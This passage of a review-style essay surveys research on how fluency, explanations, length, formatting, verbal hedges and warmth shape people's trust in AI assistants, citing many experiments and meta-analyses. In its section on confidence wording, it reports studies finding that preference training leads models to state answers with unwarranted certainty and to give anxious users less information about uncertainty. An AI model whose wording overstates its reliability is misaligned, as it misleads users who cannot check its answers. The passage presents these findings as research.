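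Reports from other people can help users who cannot check anything themselves. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the increase in belief that the model had caused. But those corrections addressed the conspiracy theory the participant had just discussed, while most false answers go to one person and are never corrected. Published accuracy tests apply more widely. A patient cannot check a diagnosis, but doctors can test an assistant on past cases with known outcomes and report how often it was right. For credence goods, this is probably the most reliable way for accuracy to affect trust, but it works only if patients hear about the results and believe the people who report them.

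## Fluency, length and explanations

A user who cannot check an answer, and has seen no test results, can still judge it by how it reads. Processing fluency is how easily a reader takes in a text. It depends partly on the reader, since a chemist gets through a chemistry paper more easily than a lawyer does. It is separate from correctness (whether the claims are true), clarity (whether the reader can tell exactly what the text claims) and detail (how many particulars it gives). "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is fluent, clear and wrong. A horoscope reads easily, but it is hard to tell what it claims. A tax statute can be correct, detailed and almost unreadable. Assistants' answers tend to be both fluent and detailed, so studies often vary the two together.

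### Why easy reading feels like truth

In 1977 Hasher and colleagues asked people on three occasions, two weeks apart, to rate how likely plausible statements were to be true. Ratings rose for statements participants had seen before, including false ones. In 1999 Reber and Schwarz found a similar effect without repetition. People judged statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true more often when the colour of the print made them easy to read.

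Readers have some reason to judge text by how easily it reads. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), a study of how to label AI-written text, cites research showing that this shortcut works when ease goes along with the quality the reader cares about. Polished prose used to take effort, and people who put that effort into the writing had often checked their facts carefully too. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, in which a signal takes enough effort that only careful people send it. With a language model, producing polished prose takes almost no effort, whether or not the facts are right. In terms of the lens model, fluency loses much of its validity as a cue, but readers keep using it. In the same study, participants gave fluent hallucinations an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance.

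Fluency may still help people choose between assistants, since a weak model that writes garbled sentences probably gets more facts wrong. But a good assistant's right and wrong answers read much alike, so fluency can raise trust in both without helping users tell them apart.

In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants could hardly tell from the text whether a chatbot's answers were accurate. They rated the accuracy of answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine before learning which were right. Correct answers averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. That is a d of about 0.17, or a correlation of about 0.08 between real and perceived accuracy, close to the invented 0.10 for users without feedback in the lens-model example. Participants did care about accuracy, since their trust rose by 0.45 points for correct answers and fell by 1.42 for incorrect ones when the researchers revealed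 the truth.

### Programming answers from an early ChatGPT

The best-known early study of this problem concerns code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. They found incorrect information in 52% of its answers, and 77% were wordier than necessary. Of the code examples, 98% were syntactically correct, but 48% contained faulty logic.

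Twelve programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with answers written by people. They failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time, even though all of them tested some of the code. When asked why, seven mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. But the programmers preferred the human answers 65% of the time and rated them more correct (4.41 against 3.21). The style of ChatGPT's answers made some errors harder to see, but overall it did not outweigh accuracy for people who could run the code.

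Language models have become much better at programming since then, so the 52% does not apply to current assistants. The 39% is also hard to apply to them, because newer models make fewer mistakes but the remaining ones may be subtler, and twelve people are too few to establish a general rate.

### What explanations do to reliance

Assistants usually add supporting details to their answers, which in principle help a reader spot mistakes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people and an invented assistant called Theta. Each participant answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and received no feedback. Theta was right on half of the questions, and its answers came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. When Theta gave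 neither an explanation nor links, people agreed with its wrong answers more often than its right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly.

| What Theta gave | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Justification rating (1–7), right | Justification rating (1–7), wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 2.6 | 2.8 |
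| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 6.0 | 5.4 |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also doubled the rating for how well Theta justified its answer, and the rating was the same whether the answer was right or wrong. The share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a correct answer fell from 71% to 28%. Sources, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, although people opened a link in only about a quarter of cases.

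However, the explanations did more good than harm. They raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and agreement with wrong answers by 4.6 points. If those increases hold at other levels of accuracy, explanations improve people's answers overall whenever the assistant is right more than about 30% of the time (4.6 / 15.6), as any useful assistant is. But they still make people more likely to accept its wrong answers.

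Three of the 12 explanations that supported a wrong answer contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered yes to the Brazil question and then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People agreed with the self-contradictory answers 70% of the time and with the other explained wrong answers 83% of the time. The contradictions arose naturally and in only three questions, so other features of those questions could explain the gap. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) includes a later experiment with Theta, in which consistency affected ratings and other signs of reliance but had no reliable effect on participants' accuracy. Once again, people's ratings of Theta's justification did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

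*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment with people who could follow an explanation but not check the answer. High-school graduates saw the model DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement of whether the model was right. It was right on four of the eight problems. The table shows four of the five groups, each of which had 25 people. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the paper's precision and recall.

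| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than their figures support. They conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people judged 60.4% of answers correctly whether they saw the full reasoning or both sides, compared with 53.8% when they saw only the answer. Each group judged about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so a difference of five points is well within chance. As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones.

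Explanations helped a great deal in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. People who saw only the AI's prediction agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right and answered correctly 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With explanations written by a language model, those rates rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. These figures imply that the AI was right on about 60% of the questions, which is what people would have scored by always following it. They scored 48.5% without explanations and 72.5% with them. Explanations likely helped because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. A reader can check each step of the explanation against the passage, whereas someone reading about Brazil's population has nothing to check the claim against.

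The length of an explanation may also matter. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals judge 15 critical-thinking answers from GPT-5, seven of which contained planted errors. The estimated chance of catching an error was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones, which ran up to 150 words. The researchers sorted the answers by length afterwards instead of writing each answer at all three lengths, so each figure rests on only a few faulty answers, and some errors may have been easier to spot.

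### Length and formatting in public model rankings

Much larger samples come from arenas, websites where a user types a request, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The votes measure preference, not trust or reliance, but they show what people favor when they compare answers.

Most arenas turn votes into rankings with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and predicts that

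P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group that ran Chatbot Arena, the best-known of these sites, added terms for differences in style:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁ × difference in length + γ₂ × difference in bold text + …)

Each γ estimates how strongly a feature is associated with winning, and β estimates how strong the model would be if both answers had the same style. The coefficient for length was 0.249, about eight times the next largest (0.031, for lists). With these controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) also found that length was the most influential style factor. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emoji and emotional tone to the controls,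 which lowered Grok-3 and raised Claude 3.7. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reported that the style coefficients stayed fairly stable from April to July 2025.

The pattern persists with current models. The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes in *RSI Arena* (2026). *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), the largest recent analysis, covers about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models in Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. After adjustment for length, formatting and language, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and one standard deviation more varied vocabulary with 17%. In an otherwise even contest, these would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 53% and 54%. Such small advantages add up when a model formats nearly every answer the same way, and the full adjustment moved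 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the rankings. Bold text mattered much less when users voted after several exchanges (3% higher odds, against 16% after one). But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the difference may not come from closer reading.

Of their measures, readability is the closest to processing fluency. Two of the three readability scores had no significant relation to winning, and the third had a small one. The readability formulas are crude, and most current models probably write readable French, which leaves little variation to detect. So the arenas offer good evidence that people favour longer and more formatted answers, but little evidence about fluency.

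Correcting for style does not clearly improve a ranking either. When Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with independent tests, the unadjusted ranking correlated at 0.72 with a broad index of capability, and the formatting-adjusted one at 0.70. The adjusted ranking's correlation was slightly lower on all seven measures they tried, though each difference could be due to chance. Longer answers can be more complete, and better models may organise their answers better, so the adjustment may remove signs of real quality along with bias. Arena voters cannot check most claims, yet their votes follow capability fairly well, which would be hard to explain if they judged style instead of performance. However, developers train models on human preferences, which Kim and colleagues suggest is probably why models give long answers by default. A feature such as length becomes a weaker sign of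 quality when developers train models to produce it.

### Rival to competence, or a route to it?

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, varied accuracy and style separately. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length (about 100 or 50 words), factual errors and language errors. For a question about stress, a version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day. Crowd workers and a team of 20 people with master's degrees, whom the researchers called experts, chose between pairs of answers. The researchers converted the choices to Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

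| Change to a correct 100-word answer | Rating lost, crowd | Rating lost, experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut to about 50 words | 121 | 133 |
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 76 | 54 |

Crowd workers penalised brevity more than major falsehoods, and grammatical mistakes about as much as falsehoods. Experts penalised falsehoods far more than brevity or grammatical mistakes. The ratings imply that, offered a long answer full of major errors and a short correct one, crowd workers would choose the false answer about 58% of the time and experts about 31%. Performance therefore outweighed style only for the experts, as one would expect if people judge by style when they do not notice errors. The expert ratings rest on only 200 comparisons, and the crowd agreed with the experts little more than expected by chance, so some crowd workers may have paid little attention.

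Someone who thinks the older findings still hold can accept all of this by arguing that style affects trust because readers use it to judge competence. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one participant wrote that the lack of an explanation made the answer "too hard to trust", and the programmers in Kabir's study said that thorough, readable answers made them believe the answers were correct. If readers do judge competence this way, the perception claim still holds but the accuracy claim is weaker, as for the users without feedback in the lens-model example.

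Alternatively, people may also trust a fluent assistant because it is pleasant to use, whatever they think of its accuracy. To tell these two possibilities apart, researchers would need to vary accuracy and style independently. They could present the same facts in a plain style and a polished one, then give each participant a set of answers that is 70% or 95% correct in one of those styles. Accuracy and style should differ only as much as they do among real assistants. Researchers should record trust and reliance separately, since Kim and colleagues measured reliance but varied explanations, not polish, and Wu and Aji asked only which answer was better.

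Because ratings of competence and trust overlap, telling half the participants the assistant's tested accuracy is a better method than asking how competent it seems. If polish raised trust by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale among people who didn't know the accuracy and by 0.1 among people who did, about 0.4 points of the effect would come from polish making the assistant seem more accurate, and 0.1 from something else, such as enjoyment. If the effect stayed near 0.5 in both groups, and participants believed the accuracy figure, polish would be affecting trust separately from perceived competence.

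## Confidence expressed in words

Stated confidence is unusual among surface cues because it concerns accuracy directly. "I'm certain" is a statement about how likely the answer is to be right, whereas length and fluency only hint at this. Users who cannot check an answer can use such statements as good evidence if they are reliable, but unreliable ones can mislead them because they still look like evidence.

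### Wording, internal probability and accuracy

Expressed confidence is how likely an answer is to be right, judging by its wording. It runs from "I'm certain it's" through "I think it's" to "I'm not sure, but maybe it's". Words that signal doubt are called hedges. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), a model wrote the same answer at five levels of confidence, the lowest of which was declining to reply.

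Internal probability is the probability a model assigns to its own answer. Researchers can sometimes calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting how often the model repeats its answer. Expressed confidence and internal probability can differ from each other and from accuracy. A model might give "5 April" an internal probability of 60%, write "The deadline is 5 April" without qualification, and be right on 45% of such questions. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that expressed confidence may reflect a learned communication style instead of the model's knowledge.

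Wording is calibrated when answers are right about as often as readers expect from the words. Two invented assistants each answer 100 questions and use the same phrases equally often.

| Wording | Readers expect | Answers | Right, assistant A | Right, assistant B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I'm certain" | 95% | 50 | 48 (96%) | 39 (78%) |
| "I'm fairly sure" | 75% | 30 | 22 (73%) | 23 (77%) |
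| "I'm not sure" | 40% | 20 | 8 (40%) | 16 (80%) |
| All answers | 78% | 100 | 78 (78%) | 78 (78%) |

Both assistants are right 78% of the time, which is what readers expect overall, but only A's wording is calibrated. Expected calibration error, a common measure, is the average gap between expected and actual accuracy for each wording, weighted by the number of answers. It is 1 point for A and 17 for B. A user with time to check 20 answers could check the ones worded "I'm not sure". This would catch 12 of A's 22 mistakes but only 4 of B's, about as many as checking 20 answers at random.

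Calibrated wording does not always help people choose which answers to check. An assistant that said "I'm fairly sure" every time and was right 75% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its wording would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC is 0.82 for A and 0.49 for B.

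### Confidence displays in older automation

Human-factors researchers studied stated confidence long before chat assistants. McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, argued that operators who know only a system's overall reliability find it hard to decide whether to follow its advice in a particular case. For example, a pilot who knows that an ice detector is right 80% of the time can't tell from that whether a given warning is wrong. The study tested whether continually updated information about a system's confidence helped pilots use an aid for detecting and handling ice in flight. Later researchers cited such studies as evidence that confidence displays can help people calibrate their trust from one case to the next.

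In a dissertation, Spain (2009) had 115 people look for hidden military targets in simulated radar images with an imperfect aid that gave its confidence as 25%, 50% or 75%. The displayed confidence affected how much people trusted and complied with the aid. Users of older automation therefore also responded to stated confidence.

The source of the confidence has changed, however. Most of the older experiments simulated the automation, so researchers could set how closely the displayed confidence matched the automation's real chance of being right. An assistant's wording is part of its answer, and the model learned that wording in the same training that taught it to answer. A decision aid without a confidence display also gives its operator no information about how likely it is to be right in a given case, whereas people read an unqualified sentence from an assistant as confident.

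### How people respond to the wording

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people obscure questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time both when the opening expressed certainty and when it was a plain statement such as "The answer is". An assistant that never hedges therefore sounds almost as sure as one that always claims certainty.

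Groups of 25 other people then played 50 rounds in which they saw the full answer and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. When the AI sounded certain only if it was right and doubtful only if it was wrong, participants made the best choice 97% of the time. The researchers had excluded the worst-performing 20% of participants to remove careless ones, so people in general would probably do less well. Even so, the result shows that people can follow an AI's accuracy closely without knowing the subject if its wording is reliable and they get feedback.

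Another group saw five wrong answers worded as certain during the first 20 rounds and relied on them 73% of the time. Their choices were right 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the next 30, although the wording had by then become perfectly reliable. The false certainty also led them to begin relying on some answers that expressed doubt, all of which were wrong.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedging in a preregistered experiment where 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. One group saw the answers without hedges. For two other groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's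 not clear, but it seems like").

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

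Compared with people who saw no hedges, those who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less, had less confidence in its answers, wanted to use it less and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of these measures. In their comments, people who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the AI's limitations (20.7% against 7.4%). People who saw impersonal hedges more often thought that the question was hard or the sources conflicted.

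The AI was equally accurate in all three groups, and the hedges were unrelated to which answers were wrong, so the wording alone changed agreement, confidence and the wish to use the system. Belief in the system's trustworthiness, which covers its perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, did not differ significantly between the groups. First-person hedging may have put people off using the system without making it seem less competent. Hedging may also have made it seem less able but more honest, with the two changes cancelling out in the average.

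### The gap between what models register and what people see

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well a model's text conveys its internal probability to readers. The 301 participants read questions with a model's answers and explanations, then estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

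The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. For people who read the models' ordinary explanations, the AUC was 0.59 to 0.60. If confidence ratings follow a normal distribution, an AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16 between people's confidence in an answer and whether it was right, compared with about 0.43 for the models' probabilities. Most of the models' information about accuracy was therefore missing from their explanations.

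People also overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included an unusually large share of questions with low internal probabilities, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of the set right. Participants who had formed their expectations in ordinary use would therefore have overestimated its accuracy on this set even if those expectations were correct. This does not explain the poor discrimination, since a good judge would still have given lower estimates to the wrong answers.

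In a second set of experiments, the researchers prompted the models to open their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied the length of the explanations. For all three models, people's confidence rose with the certainty of the wording. Longer explanations also raised people's confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of confidence, which the researchers treat as no real difference. A long explanation may therefore undo part of the effect of a hedge.

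Different people saw each question with each of the three wordings, so Steyvers and colleagues could simulate an assistant whose wording matched its internal probability by keeping only the cases where the phrase happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" for a low probability. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and discriminated better for all three models. But their own multiple-choice answers, given after seeing the model's answer, did not become more accurate. They knew too little to improve on the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, against 39% for the model on the same questions. Participants in the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues could search the internet when they had doubts, and their accuracy did improve. Users can use hedges to decide which answers to check, but this helps only if they have a way to check them.

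### How well calibrated current wording is

The models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023 expressed certainty or doubt in only about 5% of their answers to exam questions unless the prompt encouraged it. With such prompts, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. The certain answers were right more often than the doubtful ones (53% against 32%, where guessing would have scored 25%), but they were still wrong almost half the time.

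Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to the stage of training in which developers adjust a model to human preferences. Models produced more hedges than expressions of certainty before this stage, and fewer after it. They also tested a reward model, a program that scores answers as human raters would and helps to steer this training. It gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, certain ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. In the human ratings behind such models, hedges appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the preferred ones, a small difference, so raters disliked hedging less than the scores suggest. Steyvers and colleagues suggest another possible cause: a model that has already written an answer may produce the explanation that best fits it, which will tend to sound sure.

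More recent models have improved in some respects. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They allowed for a model using "perhaps" consistently but differently from people. They estimated a model's internal confidence in each answer from how often repeated answers contradicted it, then averaged these estimates for each phrase the model used. Finally, they checked how well each phrase's average predicted the model's internal confidence on new questions.

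| Model | Average error, same kind of question | Average error, different kind of question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model | 0.16 | 0.29 |

An error of 0.26 means that a phrase that corresponds to a probability of 80% on one kind of question could easily correspond to 54% on another. A user who learns what probability GPT-5's "probably" corresponds to in history questions therefore cannot safely assume the same for medicine. Different phrases also corresponded to similar probabilities within each set of questions. For most models, the ranking of the phrases was fairly consistent across sets, but much of that consistency came from counting the absence of a hedge as a phrase. Without that category, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for one of the Qwen models.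 Whether a model hedges therefore seems to be more informative than which hedge it uses.

Two features of the study limit what it shows about ordinary assistants. The prompt told the models to express uncertainty when they were unsure, so the results do not show how often they would hedge without that instruction. The study also compared wording with internal probability rather than accuracy, and a model can make the same mistake every time.

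Numerical confidence may work better than confidence expressed in words. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash for an answer and a numerical confidence on 99 trivia questions. Both were right on more than 90%. Calibration error was about 5 points for Claude and 3 for DeepSeek, with AUCs of 0.94 and 0.96. But these figures depend on only eight and nine wrong answers, and asking for confidence slightly differently moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% threshold. Among 100 claims that DeepSeek made about people's lives, false claims had an average confidence of 83%, compared with 92% for supported ones. Good calibration is also easier on trivia than on most of what people ask.

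The wording can also depend on the user. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user used anxious language. A frightened patient may therefore get less information about uncertainty than a calm one asking the same question.

The evidence suggests that a hedge from a current assistant is a reason to check its answer, but the lack of a hedge is a poor reason to skip checking. This is a problem because assistants write most of their answers without hedges, and people read unhedged statements as certain.

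### Does hedging cost trust in right answers?

Developers could object to more hedging because users may reject a correct answer if it is hedged, and may stop using an assistant that hedges often. The health study *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) supports part of this objection. The 384 people who saw structured information about the risks of language models' health answers reported less trust than the 116 who did not (2.73 against 3.13 out of 5, d = −0.45). But lower trust is harmful only where people did not trust the model too much before, and average trust scores cannot show whether they did.

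The experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues is more useful here because its results can be split by whether the AI was right. The table gives the share of participants' own answers that were correct.

| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First person: answer not hedged | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First person: answer hedged | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal: answer not hedged | 94.8% | 32.8% |
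| Impersonal: answer hedged | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Hedging led some people to reject right answers. With a first-person hedge, people lost 3.0 points when the AI was right and gained 8.4 when it was wrong. If p is the chance that an answer is right, this kind of hedge helps on average when 3.0p is less than 8.4(1 − p), or p is below about 0.74. With impersonal hedges, people lost 11.7 points and gained 15.2, so the threshold is about 0.57. These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of only eight questions.

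Hedging looked so good in this experiment because the AI was wrong half the time. Almost anything that made people doubt it would have helped. By this calculation, adding random first-person hedges to an assistant that is right 95% of the time would make its users about 2.4 points less accurate on the hedged answers. The objection is therefore correct about indiscriminate hedging, such as a standard disclaimer on every medical answer, but it is much weaker against hedging only the answers that are likely to be wrong.

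The effects of needless doubt and false certainty also change with experience. In the first 20 rounds of the study by Zhou and colleagues, one group saw five correct answers worded as doubtful. This group made the best choice 66% of the time, against 76% for the group that saw false certainty. In the remaining 30 rounds, the first group recovered to 98%, while the second reached only 86%. Over all 50 rounds, this works out to about 85% for needless doubt and 82% for false certainty. With 25 people in each group, the gap could be chance, but the faster recovery from needless doubt suggests that its harm is more temporary. Outside an experiment, users seldom get feedback after every answer, so they would probably recover more slowly from either.

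Reliable signals of confidence may even raise trust. Kim, Liao and colleagues describe an experiment by Radensky and colleagues with a conversational music recommender. Accurate confidence signals raised trust more than less accurate ones, without encouraging people to rely on the system too much. But a bad song wastes only a few minutes, so the result may not hold for medical or legal advice.

How an assistant presents its uncertainty also affects whether people check its answers. In a large experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words increased agreement with the AI. Marking it on the relations stated in an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the uncertainty information instead. Users who see some words marked as doubtful may conclude that the rest is reliable.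 They may draw the same conclusion when a well-calibrated assistant hedges one sentence in a long answer, and they would often be right.

All of these experiments varied one or two cues at a time. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that real conversations mix many cues, and that conversation records show what users type next but mostly not what they believe or do afterward. It is therefore uncertain how much a hedge would influence users in an ordinary conversation, where it may be a single phrase in a long, fluent and friendly reply.

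## Warmth and human-like manner

Friendliness is the surface cue in a reply least obviously connected to whether the answer is right, but people still judge one another by it. According to the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues, people assess others mainly on warmth, which is how well-meaning someone seems, and competence, which is how able they seem to act on their intentions. For example, a neighbour who offers to mend a boiler he doesn't understand is warm but not competent.

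Warmth is also different from agreement. If a user asks an assistant to confirm a tax deadline she has misremembered, the reply "That date catches a lot of people out, but it's 5 April" is warm but corrects her, while a bare "Yes" agrees without warmth. Flattery combines the two, and an experiment that varies warmth and agreement together cannot show which one affected trust.

Anthropomorphism means attributing human emotions, characteristics or motives to something that is not human. Social presence is the feeling of dealing with a social being. Both occur in the user's mind, but designers can encourage them with a name, a voice, jokes or the word "I".

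Researchers disagree about whether people have to see a machine as human-like before they can see it as warm. Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, examined this with 1,191 effect sizes from studies comparing automated customer-service agents with human ones. They compared a model in which human-likeness leads to warmth and competence with one in which the three impressions form side by side. The side-by-side model fit the pooled correlations much better, so an assistant can perhaps seem warm without seeming human. The evidence is preliminary, because few studies had correlated human-likeness with anything else and the better-fitting model was also more flexible.

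### Pooled studies of manner

The broadest evidence on text chatbots comes from *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (2025), which pooled 800 effect sizes from 142 papers with 41,642 participants. All the studies were experiments that varied how human-like a chatbot was. Human-like cues improved people's responses by g = 0.36 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.44). This figure is an average over attitudes, perceptions, feelings, rapport, behaviour and trust.

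The effect of 0.36 is much closer to the 0.47 that Hancock and colleagues found for attributes in their experiments than to their near-zero correlation. It converts to a correlation of about 0.18, while Yu's average for performance in experiments was 0.15. Manner and performance now seem to have effects of similar size when researchers deliberately vary them. The comparison is rough, because the 0.18 also includes outcomes other than trust and nobody knows whether experimenters varied manner and performance by comparable amounts.

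*Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health*, by Qin, Nan and colleagues, pooled 25 experiments with 4,525 participants and separated people's opinions of an agent from what they did with it. "Communication competence" here means skill at handling a relationship, so it is closer to warmth than to competence. The experiments most commonly varied it by adding empathetic replies. Other methods included small talk, humour, politeness and references to what the user had said before, though a few studies added explanations, which concern information more than manner.

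| Outcome | g (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| Opinions of the agent, including trust, liking and satisfaction | 0.45 (0.24 to 0.66) |
| Psychological outcomes, such as mood and stress | 0.49 (0.19 to 0.78) |
| Use of the agent, or intention to use it | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
| Health outcomes | 0.18 (−0.13 to 0.50) |

People clearly had better opinions of friendlier agents, but friendliness had little or no effect on use. The effect on use was also smaller in more recent studies, by about 0.04 a year, and Qin, Nan and colleagues suggest that the novelty may be wearing off. The 0.45 estimate is not for trust alone. It may also be too high, because they judged 11 of the 25 studies to have a high risk of bias and only one to have a low risk. The health figure comes from only three studies.

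In customer service, people's appraisals of an agent, which include trust, are about as closely related to its perceived warmth as to its perceived competence. In the data that Miederer and colleagues pooled, the correlations were 0.67 for warmth and 0.61 for competence. People who found an agent warm also tended to find it competent (r = 0.63), so each figure partly reflects the other. A regression on both, calculated from these three correlations, gives coefficients of 0.47 for warmth and 0.31 for competence. Their own model, which also includes human-likeness, gives 0.19 and 0.23, but it relies on only three effect sizes, from 306 people, to link human-likeness with appraisals. Neither quality is clearly a stronger predictor of appraisals. An agent's intentions matter in a shop because customers want to know whether it is recommending the best product or the most profitable one.

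Culture seems to affect whether human-likeness or usefulness matters more for trust in chatbots. Gupta and Chauhan (2026) pooled 40 publications in *Bridging the trust gap* and found that both human-like impressions and practical features, such as usefulness, raise trust. Human-likeness had the larger influence in Eastern cultures and usefulness in Western ones. Zhang and colleagues also found a stronger correlation between human-likeness and trust in Eastern samples.

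### Machines against people

Another way to estimate how much manner matters is to compare a machine with a person who performs equally well. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled 468 effect sizes from 146 such studies. A negative g means people responded less favourably to the machine.

| Response to the partner | g, machine against human (95% interval) |
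| --- | --- |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 (−0.61 to −0.30) |
| Perceived likeability | −0.35 (−0.54 to −0.16) |
| Perceived social presence | −0.28 (−0.52 to −0.05) |
| Reported trust | −0.11 (−0.23 to 0.01) |
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 (−0.16 to 0.12) |

People liked the machines less and had less sense that someone was there, but trusted them about as much. The data favour no difference in trusting behaviour by about 13 to 1, but no difference in reported trust by only about 3 to 1, so a small difference in reported trust remains possible.

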